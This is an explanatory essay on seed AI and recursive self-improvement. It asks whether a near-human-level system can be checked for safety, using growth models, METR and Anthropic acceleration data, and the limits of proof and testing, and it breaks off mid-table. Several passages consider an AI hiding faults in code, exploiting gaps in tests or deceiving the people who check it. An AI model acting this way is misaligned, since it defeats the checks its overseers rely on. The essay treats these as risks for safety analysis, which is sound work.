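# Can a seed AI near human-level intelligence be judged safe to build, and how far can it safely improve itself?

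## What a seed AI is, and the argument in outline

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence designed to improve its own intelligence. People write the first version, and the system then does some or all of the work of making itself, or a replacement for itself, more capable. This matters for AI safety because the last version may have little in common with the first. Engineers can study and test the program they wrote, but after many rounds of self-improvement the running program is one that no human designed. The questions are whether anyone could judge such a system safe enough to switch on, and how far they could then let it improve itself.

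According to one argument, people could judge a seed AI safe to build because a century of human work would produce a machine that starts out only somewhat smarter than its makers. They could check a machine with such a small lead for danger, but not one with a large lead, so it would have to stop improving itself, or be checked again, at the point where checking fails. Most of the difficulty lies in defining "somewhat smarter" and "check".

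### From Good's machine to Yudkowsky's seed

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it, instead of programming an adult mind directly. The mathematician I. J. Good turned from education to self-design in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. In the seed AI argument, the makers have to keep control without the machine's advice.

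In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) pairs Good's passage with one by John von Neumann, who described a critical size for automata that build other automata. Automata above that size can produce others more complex than themselves, while below it the process degenerates. A seed AI would have to start above some similar threshold. Yampolskiy wrote that the fundamental open problem of the field is whether a system of any capability can deliberately invent a more capable one.

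Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, coined the term "seed AI". His 2001 *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* has a section on the goal systems of seed AIs. The wiki of LessWrong, the online forum he founded, describes a seed AI as an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system competent across the whole range of human intellectual work) that rewrites its own source code without human intervention. Under that description, the first program would probably start with very little intelligence and improve itself to human level and beyond. The argument about a century of work concerns a special case, in which people develop the system to roughly their own level and only then let it take over its own improvement.

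"Roughly their own level" needs a careful definition. As Yampolskiy points out, intelligence has no value on its own, only relative to the problems it can solve, and a general-purpose system may get better in one area while it gets worse in another. A program can be far ahead of people at recall and behind them at planning a week's work. The abilities that matter for a safety check are those that affect the check itself: how well the system could hide a fault, exploit a gap in a test, or write code that reviewers cannot follow. The *checker* is whatever people, AI systems or formal procedures decide whether the system is safe enough to build or run, and the *capability gap* is how much more able the system is than its checker at those tasks. A seed AI near human level is one whose capability gap over its human makers is small.

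### Three kinds of self-enhancement

*Self-enhancement* means an AI making itself more capable or designing a more capable *successor*. Some forms involve much deeper changes than others.

A system can improve by learning more without changing its design. In the training method STaR, a language model works through problems, keeps the reasoning that led to right answers and trains on it, which changes its internal weights. The LessWrong wiki treats this as less than true self-improvement. It compares the system to a person who studies mathematics and knows more but has not improved their ability to learn, whereas a seed AI would improve that ability. The distinction isn't sharp, since someone who knows mathematics will learn physics faster. Learning also makes a system's safety harder to judge. Bieger et al. (2015) argue in *Safe Baby AGI* that an adaptive system's behaviour depends on its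 experience as well as its initial design, and that nobody can predict that behaviour over the middle to long term in a complex environment, even with the full source code. If they are right, a safety judgment based on the design becomes outdated as the system learns from its ordinary work.

A system can also improve the tools and software around a fixed model. This layer, called the *harness*, consists of the standing instructions, tool definitions, memory stores, skill libraries and control code that turn a model into an agent that can act. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, is a coding agent that rewrites its own code while its language model stays fixed. People can read every such edit, which makes this the easiest kind of self-enhancement to inspect, but the edits accumulate for as long as the agent runs.

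The deepest change is to design a new model. No public system does all of this alone, but Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve does part of it by discovering algorithms that are used to improve the infrastructure for developing AI. *Levels of AI Self-Improvement* similarly distinguishes evolutionary changes, which adjust a system, from revolutionary ones, which promise larger gains but carry a higher chance that the AI loses its alignment with human aims, stops working or ends up at war with its other versions. That ranking comes from reasoning about hypothetical systems, and no experiment supports it. It is consistent, though, with the fact that a checker can reuse less of the old evidence when more of the system is new.

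Self-enhancement becomes *recursive self-improvement* when each gain also makes the system better at making the next one. Applying a program to itself is not enough. Yampolskiy gives the example of an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs faster, running on its own source code. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the next 3%, and after a few more it stops improving. Buying more memory does not count either, because it doesn't make the system better at improving itself, though inventing a faster kind of memory would count. Yampolskiy reserves the term for systems whose gains grow over time, and in 2015 he knew of no working example. The safety question already arises in the weaker case, where gains shrink but still add up to more change than the makers can check.

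### What today's systems do

By 2026 fragments of this had become ordinary engineering. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a preprint from July, sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by what the system improves and by who validates the improvement. Their categories for what improves, with the number of papers in each, were these:

| What the system improves | Typical methods | Papers |
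|---|---|---|
| Its behaviour in deployment | Revising its own drafts, updating weights during use, editing its harness | 393 |
| Its policy, through training | Training on data or rewards that it generated itself | 340 |
| Its evaluator, the signal that defines "better" | Building stronger judges, verifiers and reward models | 318 |
| The research process | Proposing hypotheses, running experiments, discovering algorithms | 139 |

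The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety.

Chen and colleagues distinguish three ways to validate changes. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, an automatic signal such as a test suite scores the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements with no human review. Nearly all the surveyed work has a human on the loop, and nearly all of it is what Chen and colleagues call bounded self-refinement, in which the system improves against a fixed, external evaluator. Open-ended recursive self-improvement, in which the system also rewrites the standard that defines "better", is rare in the literature.

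Part of the reason is that closed loops often worked badly. Earlier experiments found that language models largely fail to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and sometimes make their answers worse. Most newer systems therefore base the criticism on something external, such as the result of running the code, a retrieved document or the output of a formal solver. Chen and colleagues observe that the stronger the evaluator, the stronger the demonstrated self-improvement, with formal verifiers at the top and a model's unaided opinion of itself at the bottom.

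The survey may miss the most advanced practice, because AI companies publish only what they choose to. Chen and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic, the company that develops the model Claude, as motivation and not as evidence. As of May 2026, Claude reportedly wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, while people still chose which research problems to pursue. The survey's classification is also imprecise in borderline cases, since a single annotator made it with the help of keyword rules. The broad picture of the published work holds despite both weaknesses, but the near-absence of closed loops in papers is poor evidence about what happens inside the companies.

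This classification also doesn't establish whether a system is safe, because an evaluator in the survey's sense measures whether a change is an improvement. For example, a test suite for a faster sorting routine checks speed and correctness on its own test cases, but it isn't designed to detect danger. A human on the loop may likewise be auditing only performance. The seed AI argument requires a check on safety, which is different from performance and usually harder to measure.

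### The argument in six steps

The argument seems to have no standard published version. It circulated as an aside in early online discussions of AI risk, and the numbered version below is a reconstruction.

1. Building the first seed AI takes long human effort, say a century.
2. The first seed AI is therefore only somewhat smarter than its makers.
3. Makers can check the safety of a system that is modestly superior to them.
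4. Makers cannot check the safety of a system that is vastly superior to them.
5. So the makers may be able to judge the seed AI safe to build.
6. The seed AI's self-enhancement is safe only as far as checking reaches.

Several parts of the argument resemble ideas from known sources. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for lay readers, describes a slow scenario close to the first three steps. Machines reach average human intelligence in 2070 and Einstein's level in 2120, which leaves fifty years in which some people are still smarter than the machines and can "test and retest their programming". That opportunity depends entirely on the slow pace, which continues after the machines pass human level, so that they reach an IQ of 340 only in 2190. The seed AI argument allows for a sudden acceleration once the machine takes over its own development, so it needs a limit on self-improvement.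 Yampolskiy described a similar limit earlier, writing that ideally one would program a seed AI to improve itself up to a certain level of intelligence, then pause and wait for instructions.

There are two ways to argue from a century of work (1) to a small lead (2). The first is that even a century is too short for unaided humans to build something enormously smarter than themselves. If so, a seed AI that arrived after twenty years would be, if anything, less of a threat. The second is that a long effort is a sign that progress comes in small steps, so the makers will notice when the AI reaches their own level and will not overshoot. On this argument, an early arrival would be bad news. The informal version used the first argument, and support for one should not be counted as support for the other.

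Step 3 is true by definition if "modestly" superior means that the gap is small enough for the makers to check the AI. The claim that needs support is then that the seed AI's lead is that small. Step 3 is a substantive claim only if someone can first measure the gap with an independent test and then find out whether checks work at that size.

### What rests on what

A little notation helps here. Let *g* be the seed AI's initial lead over its makers, and let *L* be the *limit of checking*, the largest lead at which the makers' checks still give reliable verdicts. A seed AI is checkable when *g* ≤ *L*. Steps 2 and 3 together amount to that inequality, and step 4 adds that *L* is finite. The room for self-enhancement under the makers' own checks is then

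*L* − *g*.

So the more capable the first version is, the less it can safely improve itself. If its makers build the seed AI at the limit of what they can check, it cannot safely improve itself at all. The informal version left a little room for improvement because it assumed that people might be able to check something slightly smarter than they could build. The formula treats ability as a single number, which it is not, and assumes that the checkers' ability stays fixed. If the checkers become more capable, the limit rises. Stuart Armstrong tries to exploit this by proposing a chain of AIs in which each vouches for a slightly more capable one.

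The conclusion that the makers may judge the seed AI safe to build (5) depends on the AI's lead being small and on the makers being able to check a system with such a lead. Even if both hold, the conclusion is weak, because a system that people can check may still fail the check, and the argument gives no reason to expect it to pass.

The limit on self-enhancement (6) rests on different premises from the case for building a seed AI. If the first seed AI takes five years instead of a hundred, or comes out far ahead of its makers, the case for building it fails because they cannot reliably check it. The limit still holds, and it then rules out the first version as well as its successors. If makers cannot reliably check even a slightly superior system, the limit drops to human level or below. The limit would rule out nothing only if step 4 were false and checks worked no matter how far the system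 was ahead of its makers.

Read strictly, though, that last step goes too far, because a successor beyond the limit might be safe even if nobody had good reason to believe so. The claim "can be judged safe only as far as checking reaches" follows almost directly from step 4. The claim "must stop there" also needs a rule that nobody should run what nobody can check. A developer who fears that a less careful rival will get there first may reject that rule while accepting the rest of the argument. Stopping self-enhancement would not guarantee a small gap either. *Levels of AI Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that AI reaches a "mild superintelligence", equal to the combined intelligence of humanity, without recursive self-improvement.

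The makers must repeat the safety check more often if less of an earlier result still applies to each new version. Yampolskiy notes that a safety proof applies only to the source code it covers, so each rewrite needs a new proof, although he suspects that slightly changed code would be easier to prove safe again than entirely new code.

An older passage on the LessWrong wiki proposes a way around these problems. It argues that a seed AI with a friendly goal and enough skill at prediction would foresee which modifications would alter that goal and decline to make them, so it would remain safe indefinitely. If so, a single check at the start would cover every later version, however large the gap becomes. The makers would only have to get the goal and the seed AI's predictions about its own modifications right, but a mistake in either would pass to every successor, and the makers would be unable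 to check the later ones.

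## Whether long development means only a small lead over the makers

The first two steps of the argument are that a seed AI takes very long to build and that its lead over its makers will therefore be small. The best case for this starts from the fact that engineers build a system, test it, and then build a slightly better one. Suppose that no version improves on the one before by more than *δ*. If one version is at or below human level and the next is above human level, the next is above it by at most *δ*. So *g* ≤ *δ*, and the makers can check the system as long as *δ* is no larger than *L*, the limit of checking.

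How far the AI ends up ahead of its makers depends on the size of the last step in ability, not on how many years development took. One project might spend ninety-nine years on failed designs and then overshoot human level with the first design that works, while another might reach that level in ten years through two hundred small releases. A long effort is evidence that the last step will be small only if the makers spent the time producing working systems of gradually rising ability.

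The history of the field gives some support for small steps. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014), an essay that favours gradual change, points out that neural networks arrived in stages and that even a groundbreaking advance in machine learning may only halve the error rate. It also argues that large gaps should be rare because companies turn a system into a product as soon as it brings modest gains, rather than waiting until it is complete. The essay quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who in nine years as an AI researcher never saw a choice of architecture make a huge difference over other reasonable choices. But these observations concern typical steps, and the argument needs a limit on the size of one particular step.

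The premise of a century was a fairly bold guess in 2014, when the essay's author gave odds of about 75% that people would build human-level AI within roughly 300 years, barring disasters. By November 2026, OpenAI was claiming strong progress towards an AI researcher by March 2028, as The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That would be 78 years after Turing proposed his child machine, so a century is not far wrong if the count starts in 1950, but far too long if it starts with language models.

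But those 78 years would not all be unaided human work, because AI systems already do part of the research. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests counting unaided human intelligence as 1 and an AI that can build a smarter AI as 2, with ordinary software raising people to 1.1, 1.2, then 1.3. If so, the makers of the first seed AI would be people with very good tools, and the system's lead over them would be smaller than its lead over unaided people. The smaller lead is the relevant one only if the tools help people check the system as much as they help build it.

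### Why a maker can build something far more able

A stronger version of step 2 would be that the lead must be small in principle, because nobody can put more intelligence into a machine than they have themselves. One mathematical argument seems to support this. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A program sealed off from the world cannot raise its own complexity, because its starting code already determines everything it will compute. So if more intelligence required more complexity, such a program could never become more intelligent.

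In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky rejects the idea that a builder must be as smart as what it builds, which he compares to claiming that Einstein's mother "must have been one heck of a physicist". He argues that complexity does not determine ability, since random noise has the highest complexity possible for its length and no ability at all. He also imagines a 400-bit program that simulates a universe in which life evolves and builds civilisations across galaxies. By definition, such a civilisation contains at most 400 bits of complexity, much less than the programmer's brain, but it would be far better at mathematics than the programmer.

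His thought experiment requires unlimited computing power, so it removes a barrier in principle but doesn't make it likely that real engineers will build something far more intelligent than themselves. Deep Blue's programmers did build a machine that surpassed them, though only at chess, and it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky notes that they could foresee that it would win but not which moves it would play. Anyone who could predict every move would have to play at least as well as the machine.

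Faster or more plentiful hardware could also put a system far ahead of its makers. *Superintelligence FAQ* describes moving a human-level AI from the computers that ran the Go program AlphaGo to the fastest supercomputer of 2016, which was two hundred times as powerful. If the extra power only made the system faster, an Einstein who had one revolutionary idea every five years would have one about every nine days. The design would be unchanged, so a rule that keeps design steps small would not prevent this jump. Copying has a similar effect, since fifty times the hardware can run fifty human-level AIs. The bound *δ* must therefore cover speed and the number of copies as well as the design, and the makers have to choose the speed and number of copies before they check the system.

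### How wide the human range is

Small steps also help less if the whole human range is narrow. *Superintelligence FAQ* illustrates this with two invented scales of intelligence. On both, computers match rats in 2020 and gain two points a year. In the first, the slow scenario described earlier, an average human scores 100 and Einstein 200, so computers take fifty years to get from one to the other. The second scale follows evolutionary distance and puts a chimpanzee at 60, a "village idiot" at 90, an average human at 98 and Einstein at 100. Computers then match the average human in 2054 and Einstein in 2055, and by 2060 they are as far beyond Einstein as he is beyond the village idiot.

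The case for the second scale is that evolution took about fifty million years to get from the first rat-like creatures to chimpanzees, but only about five million to get from chimpanzees to humans. It needed no further time to produce Einstein, who came from ordinary human variation. Center on Long-Term Risk replies that selection in mammals acted mostly on traits other than intelligence, so these times are a poor measure of how difficult each step was. It accepts, though, that small changes to a brain can make a huge difference to its owner's abilities.

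The history of computer Go looks more like the second scale. A long effort with gradual improvements ended in a large lead. In 1997 the best program won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old who had given it a large handicap. According to *Superintelligence FAQ*, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game as late as September 2015, and in March 2016 AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Makers who compared their program with professionals once a year could have missed the interval in which it was only slightly better than the professionals. Go players can see the whole board and have a limited list of legal moves, which makes the game easy for computers in one respect. Research has neither feature, so a research system may spend longer in the human range.

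### Ahead at some tasks and behind at others

Both invented scales treat intelligence as a single number, but no single number describes the systems of 2026 well. In November, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, published new measurements by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some of the tasks required judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, which is its own staff's job, and the staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the source for these results, also reports that some abilities continue to improve exponentially and that models are stronger at coding than at judgment.

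Such unevenness can make a seed AI's initial lead larger. A seed AI has to do all of AI research, including the parts that need judgment, so it cannot take over the research until its weakest necessary skill is good enough. Its stronger skills keep improving in the meantime. Suppose that a model matches expert programmers now, that its research judgment needs two more years, and that the length of the programming tasks it can complete doubles every four months. When it can run the research alone, it will manage programming tasks 2⁶ = 64 times as long as today's. Reviewers looking for faults it has hidden in its code would then have to contend with its larger lead in programming, even though its judgment had only just reached human level.

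"Somewhat smarter" also needs a unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no good scale like the one for temperature, where each extra degree means the same amount of extra heat. Benchmark scores can rank models, but a ten-point rise may be a small gain in one part of the range and a very large one in another. Makers can therefore know that a new version is better than the old one without knowing whether the step was smaller than *δ*.

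### How fast the lead could grow

Everything so far concerns the lead on the day the makers switch the system on, and the system may then improve itself. A simple equation describes the possibilities:

d*I*/d*t* = *c* · *I*^*k*

Here *I* is the system's intelligence, *t* is time, *c* sets the overall speed of improvement, and the exponent *k* measures how strongly present intelligence speeds up further gains. Center on Long-Term Risk contrasts two cases. When people do all the work and their ability stays constant, *k* is 0 and intelligence grows linearly. When the system improves itself at a rate proportional to its own intelligence, *k* is 1 and growth is exponential. Each doubling takes longer than the last if *k* is below 1, and less time if *k* is above 1. Above 1, the equation gives infinite intelligence after a finite time, which in reality means that growth continues until some physical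 limit stops it.

If human level is 1 and the system starts there, the solution is *I*^(1−*k*) = 1 + (1−*k*)*ct* for every *k* except 1, where it is *I* = e^(*ct*). With *c* at 0.1 a year, so that every system starts out improving by 10% a year, the results are these:

| Exponent *k* | Type of growth | Years to twice human level | Years to ten times human level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Linear | 10 | 90 |
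| 0.5 | Quadratic | 8.3 | 43 |
| 1 | Exponential | 6.9 | 23 |
| 2 | Infinite after 10 years | 5 | 9 |

After the first year all four systems are between 10% and 11% above human level. Makers who watched that year closely could hardly tell which of the four they had built, although one will take 90 years to reach ten times human level and another will take 9. The initial lead is the same in every row, so even a perfect defence of step 2 would not settle how fast the system grows later.

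Yudkowsky's 2013 paper addresses the same question with a different quantity, the multiplication factor. In a nuclear reactor, this is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. For an AI, it is the number of further improvements of similar size that each improvement leads to. If the factor is below 1, self-improvement dies out, which Yudkowsky calls a fizzle. A factor slightly above 1 gives steady growth like that of the world economy, and a factor far above 1 gives an explosion.

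The time between generations also matters. In the first reactor, in 1942, the factor was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The rise was slow because a small share of the neutrons emerged late, from the breakdown of fission products. Without those late neutrons, the same factor would have doubled the level every tenth of a second. Similarly, an AI that had to wait for a new chip factory before each improvement would leave people time to react, while one that could rewrite its own software might not.

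Yudkowsky expects fast growth, and his main example is Moore's law, the long-running doubling of computing power roughly every eighteen months. The human engineers behind this trend thought at a constant speed. If they ran on the computers they were designing, the first doubling would take eighteen months, the next nine, and the one after that four and a half, so all the doublings together would never take more than 36 months. This is the case *k* = 2 in the equation above, because faster chips both count as progress and speed up the engineers who make it. Yudkowsky does not believe the 36-month figure, but he thinks research would speed up substantially, because otherwise chips would have to become much harder to design at exactly the moment when AIs took over the work.

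Hanson, who debated the subject with Yudkowsky at length, thinks that difficulty rises with ability. Computers have made engineers much more capable for decades, and average IQ scores rose throughout the twentieth century. Moore's law did not accelerate, though, because the design problems also became harder. Students learn the most valuable ideas first and gain less from later schooling. Hanson grants that faster minds would raise output, but argues that this may be a one-time gain that doesn't permanently raise the growth rate. He also doubts that a small project could get far ahead of everyone else, since it would have to become better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning.

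Past cases do not settle the dispute. Chess programs need exponentially more computing power for each steady gain in rating, which favours Hanson. Yet Yudkowsky notes that a later program, Deep Rybka 3, was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue with about a fifth of the computing power, so better algorithms more than made up for the weaker hardware. Both men also appealed to their sense of how AI research works. Yudkowsky cited a single DeepMind program that learned dozens of Atari games from the screen image alone as an example of one insight replacing many specialists. Center on Long-Term Risk answers that this program played *Ms. Pac-Man* worse than people do, and that other researchers mastered the game two years later by concentrating only on it.

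The exponent *k* also depends on the scale. If *I* grows linearly, e^*I* grows exponentially, so the same system has an exponent of 0 on one scale and 1 on the other. Without the kind of scale that Lewis finds missing, nobody can infer *k* from a benchmark. Evidence about mechanisms is more useful, such as how much of the research AI does and which parts of the work do not speed up.

### Repeating a century of work

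A second calculation shows how much those slow parts matter. Suppose people needed a hundred years to build the first seed AI, and the seed AI and its copies then do research fifty times as fast. If every part of the work speeds up equally, they can repeat the century of work in two years. But if people spent half of that century waiting for experiments that cannot be hurried, only the other fifty years shrink to one, and the total is 51 years.

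In general, if a fraction *w* of the work cannot be hurried and the rest goes *s* times as fast, a century of work takes

100 × (*w* + (1−*w*)/*s*) years.

If waiting takes up a tenth of the total instead of half, the time needed drops from 51 years to just under twelve. Once waiting takes up most of the remaining time, speeding up the researchers further has little effect. Yudkowsky calculates that a mind running a million times as fast as a human one would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. In the example with fifty years of waiting, such minds would finish only about a year sooner than researchers fifty times as fast as humans.

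The fraction *w* can change. Fast researchers could reduce the waiting by analysing each result more thoroughly, choosing better experiments or running more of them at once, but later discoveries may need larger experiments than earlier ones did. The century humans took is therefore a doubtful guide to how long the AI would take. It is least reassuring if people spent most of that century thinking, because the AI can shorten that part.

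Thomas Kwa of METR applies similar reasoning to programming. If the rest of the work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise total output only up to a limit. For example, if the rest originally took half the time, output can at most double. His colleagues disagree about whether the bottleneck is that strict.

### What the measurements of 2026 add

The best-known measure of AI progress is METR's *time horizon*. METR times people on many tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. An early-2026 forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. METR had earlier estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, and Newsroom America gives a doubling time of about four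 months for the trend before the November update. The forum post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once training by trial and error took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power.

The most direct evidence on whether AI speeds up its own development comes from inside Anthropic. METR investigated the company for eleven weeks, with access to internal data and staff, and published the results in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

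METR's main figure uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. According to The Indian Express, METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and it attributed most of the speedup to AI. People still directed the research and used AI mainly as an assistant, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

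Anthropic's own statements were more cautious. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's public report in August described the speed-up from AI as considerable but less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but conceded that the speed-up might plausibly have passed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the same private report. A few weeks later, the safety documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. In response to METR's assessment, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the research but that it was hard to say exactly how much, in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*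 (2026).

These figures are all compatible with a speed-up somewhat below 2, and all depend on data that outsiders cannot examine. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR also warns that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways. The acceleration seems real, but its exact size is much less certain.

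Anthropic staff who used the most capable internal model gave a far higher estimate, saying they were on average about twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI. Under the formula for the century of work, this is consistent with an overall factor of 1.9 if about 48% of the work gained nothing from AI. If so, even infinitely fast AI could raise the pace to only a little over twice the old rate. But METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress, which makes it more likely that the staff overestimated their gains. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already concluded that a staff survey was little evidence of the overall risk, partly because people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. The calculation is also rough, because the staff described the latest model while the factor of 1.9 covers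 a whole year.

The same review criticised Anthropic for overlooking that AI research might accelerate substantially before AI could do all of it. The seed AI argument has a similar gap, because it describes people working alone for a century and then handing over to a machine. At Anthropic the handover has been gradual, and development sped up while people were still in charge. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

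In a 2014 essay, the Center on Long-Term Risk argued that improving a system much less intelligent than oneself is easier than improving an equal, so progress should be fastest while AI is far behind its makers and slow down as it catches up. At Anthropic, progress instead sped up between 2025 and 2026, at least on benchmarks. But the models still lacked research judgment, so the prediction remains untested for systems that must improve themselves without more intelligent designers.

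Other evidence suggests that the acceleration is narrower than the headline figures imply. Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, found acceleration in three measures of progress, but they mostly cover programming and mathematics. Models are easy to train in those fields because computers can check the answers automatically, and other kinds of work may not have sped up as much. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam compares benchmark trends with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He finds that models complete far shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks, and that the length of real-work tasks completed at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's trend would predict.

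### How long a lead would stay modest

With a measured rate, we can estimate how long the makers would have before their checks stop working. Suppose a seed AI starts at the makers' level and the checks work until it can handle tasks some fixed number of times longer than it could at the start. Nobody knows this number, so the table gives three possibilities.

| Growth in task length before checks fail | Time at a four-month doubling | Time at a seven-month doubling |
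|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 8 months | 14 months |
| 10 times | 13 months | 23 months |
| 100 times | 27 months | 47 months |

On these assumptions, the lead stays modest for between eight months and four years, or half as long if the seed AI doubles the pace of its own improvement. The fifty years of the slow scenario would require much slower progress than any of these measurements show, or a limit on what the makers can check that is so distant they would hardly need to worry about it. If Naam is right about real work, the periods would be longer, but his data cover only a few months.

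Part of the uncertainty is statistical. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons while allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the horizons double every four months, an error of that size shifts the date a model passes any given level by about five months, more than half of the shortest period in the table.

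A steady doubling time for AI time horizons also does not imply equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the early growth in horizons may therefore overstate how much the models improved.

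Even an accurate time horizon would be a weak proxy for the capability gap. The horizon measures how long a job a model can finish, while the gap concerns whether the model could deceive or confuse the people who check it. A model might complete a month-long programming job that its makers can verify in an afternoon with a good set of tests. Another might fail at every long job but find, within minutes, a flaw in a test that its makers have overlooked for years. The horizon also defines a task's length by the time people take to do it. People have completed nearly every task in the set, and a task that no person can do has no human time to record. A rising horizon therefore shows that a model can take on longer pieces of human work, but not how far it has gone beyond what people can do.

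## What it takes to judge an AI safe, and whether one slightly above human level can pass

The third step of the argument is that makers can check the safety of a system that is only modestly superior to them. When an engineer judges a bridge safe, the judgment covers a stated load and margin, and it holds only until somebody alters the bridge. The makers of a seed AI similarly have to state what they will use it for, what probability of disaster they will tolerate, what evidence would satisfy them, and whether they are judging only the version they built or also whatever it turns itself into.

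### The terms of the judgment

How safe a system is depends on where and how it is used. A model that proves theorems on a computer with no outside connection has few ways to hurt anyone, but it would have many if it were given a hospital's passwords. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) describe the developer's task as showing that a system is safe enough in a given operational context.

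Safety also has to be judged separately for building a system and for releasing it. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a system at the "High" level, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm. If a system could open up new routes, it is at the "Critical" level and needs safeguards during development as well. Self-improvement is one of the three capabilities the company tracks this way. A seed AI belongs under the stricter rule because it could do damage during training. The thresholds may change, though, since OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

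How much risk is tolerable depends on how bad a failure would be. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm, a phrase that sets no numerical limit. A one in 10,000 chance of an accident that kills 5,000 people would cause half a death on average, while the same chance of killing all eight billion people would cause 800,000. Makers who believe they could recover from any failure can therefore accept much weaker evidence of safety than makers who believe they would get only one try.

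The evidence must also be something an unsafe system would probably fail to produce. Passing an unsafe system is called a *false acceptance*. Suppose that one in ten candidate systems is unsafe and that a check passes 95% of the safe ones. If the check catches 90% of the unsafe ones, a system that passes has about a 1.2% chance of being unsafe. If it catches only 20% of them, the chance is 8.6%, not much lower than the 10% before the check. Passing a safety test therefore means little without an estimate of how often unsafe systems would pass it too.

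Finally, the makers have to say which versions their verdict covers. They could limit it to the first version and keep self-improvement switched off until they have checked again. That is enough to call the seed AI safe to build, as long as they can keep self-improvement off. Judging everything the system may become is far more ambitious, and OpenAI does not claim to be able to do it. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, the company wrote in September 2026 that fully autonomous recursive self-improvement was not happening, and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely".

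### Proof

The strongest evidence would be a mathematical proof. The makers would write a *specification*, a statement of what the system must and must not do, and prove that the program meets it on every possible input. Programmers can do this for small, well-defined jobs. For example, they can prove that a sorting program always returns the same items it received, in ascending order, for every possible list, including those nobody will ever test.

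A seed AI acts on people and machines outside the computer, so a proof of its safety would need a mathematical description of harm and of the relevant part of the world. If either description were wrong, the system could be dangerous even if the proof were valid. In sketches of possible safety arguments, Anthropic judged that a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible. It aimed instead for a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that puts an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

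### How far testing can go

Testing needs no theory of how a system works, and its limits are easy to calculate. Suppose that a system fails at each task with probability *p* and that the failures are independent. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the largest failure rate that is still believable after a clean run, we look for the *p* at which such a run would have had only a 5% chance:

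(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After *n* trials without a failure, the makers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, 2.996, rounded up. The table shows how many trials are needed for different failure rates, and how long one person would take to review them at an hour each, working 1,800 hours a year.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time to review them |
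|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 2 months |
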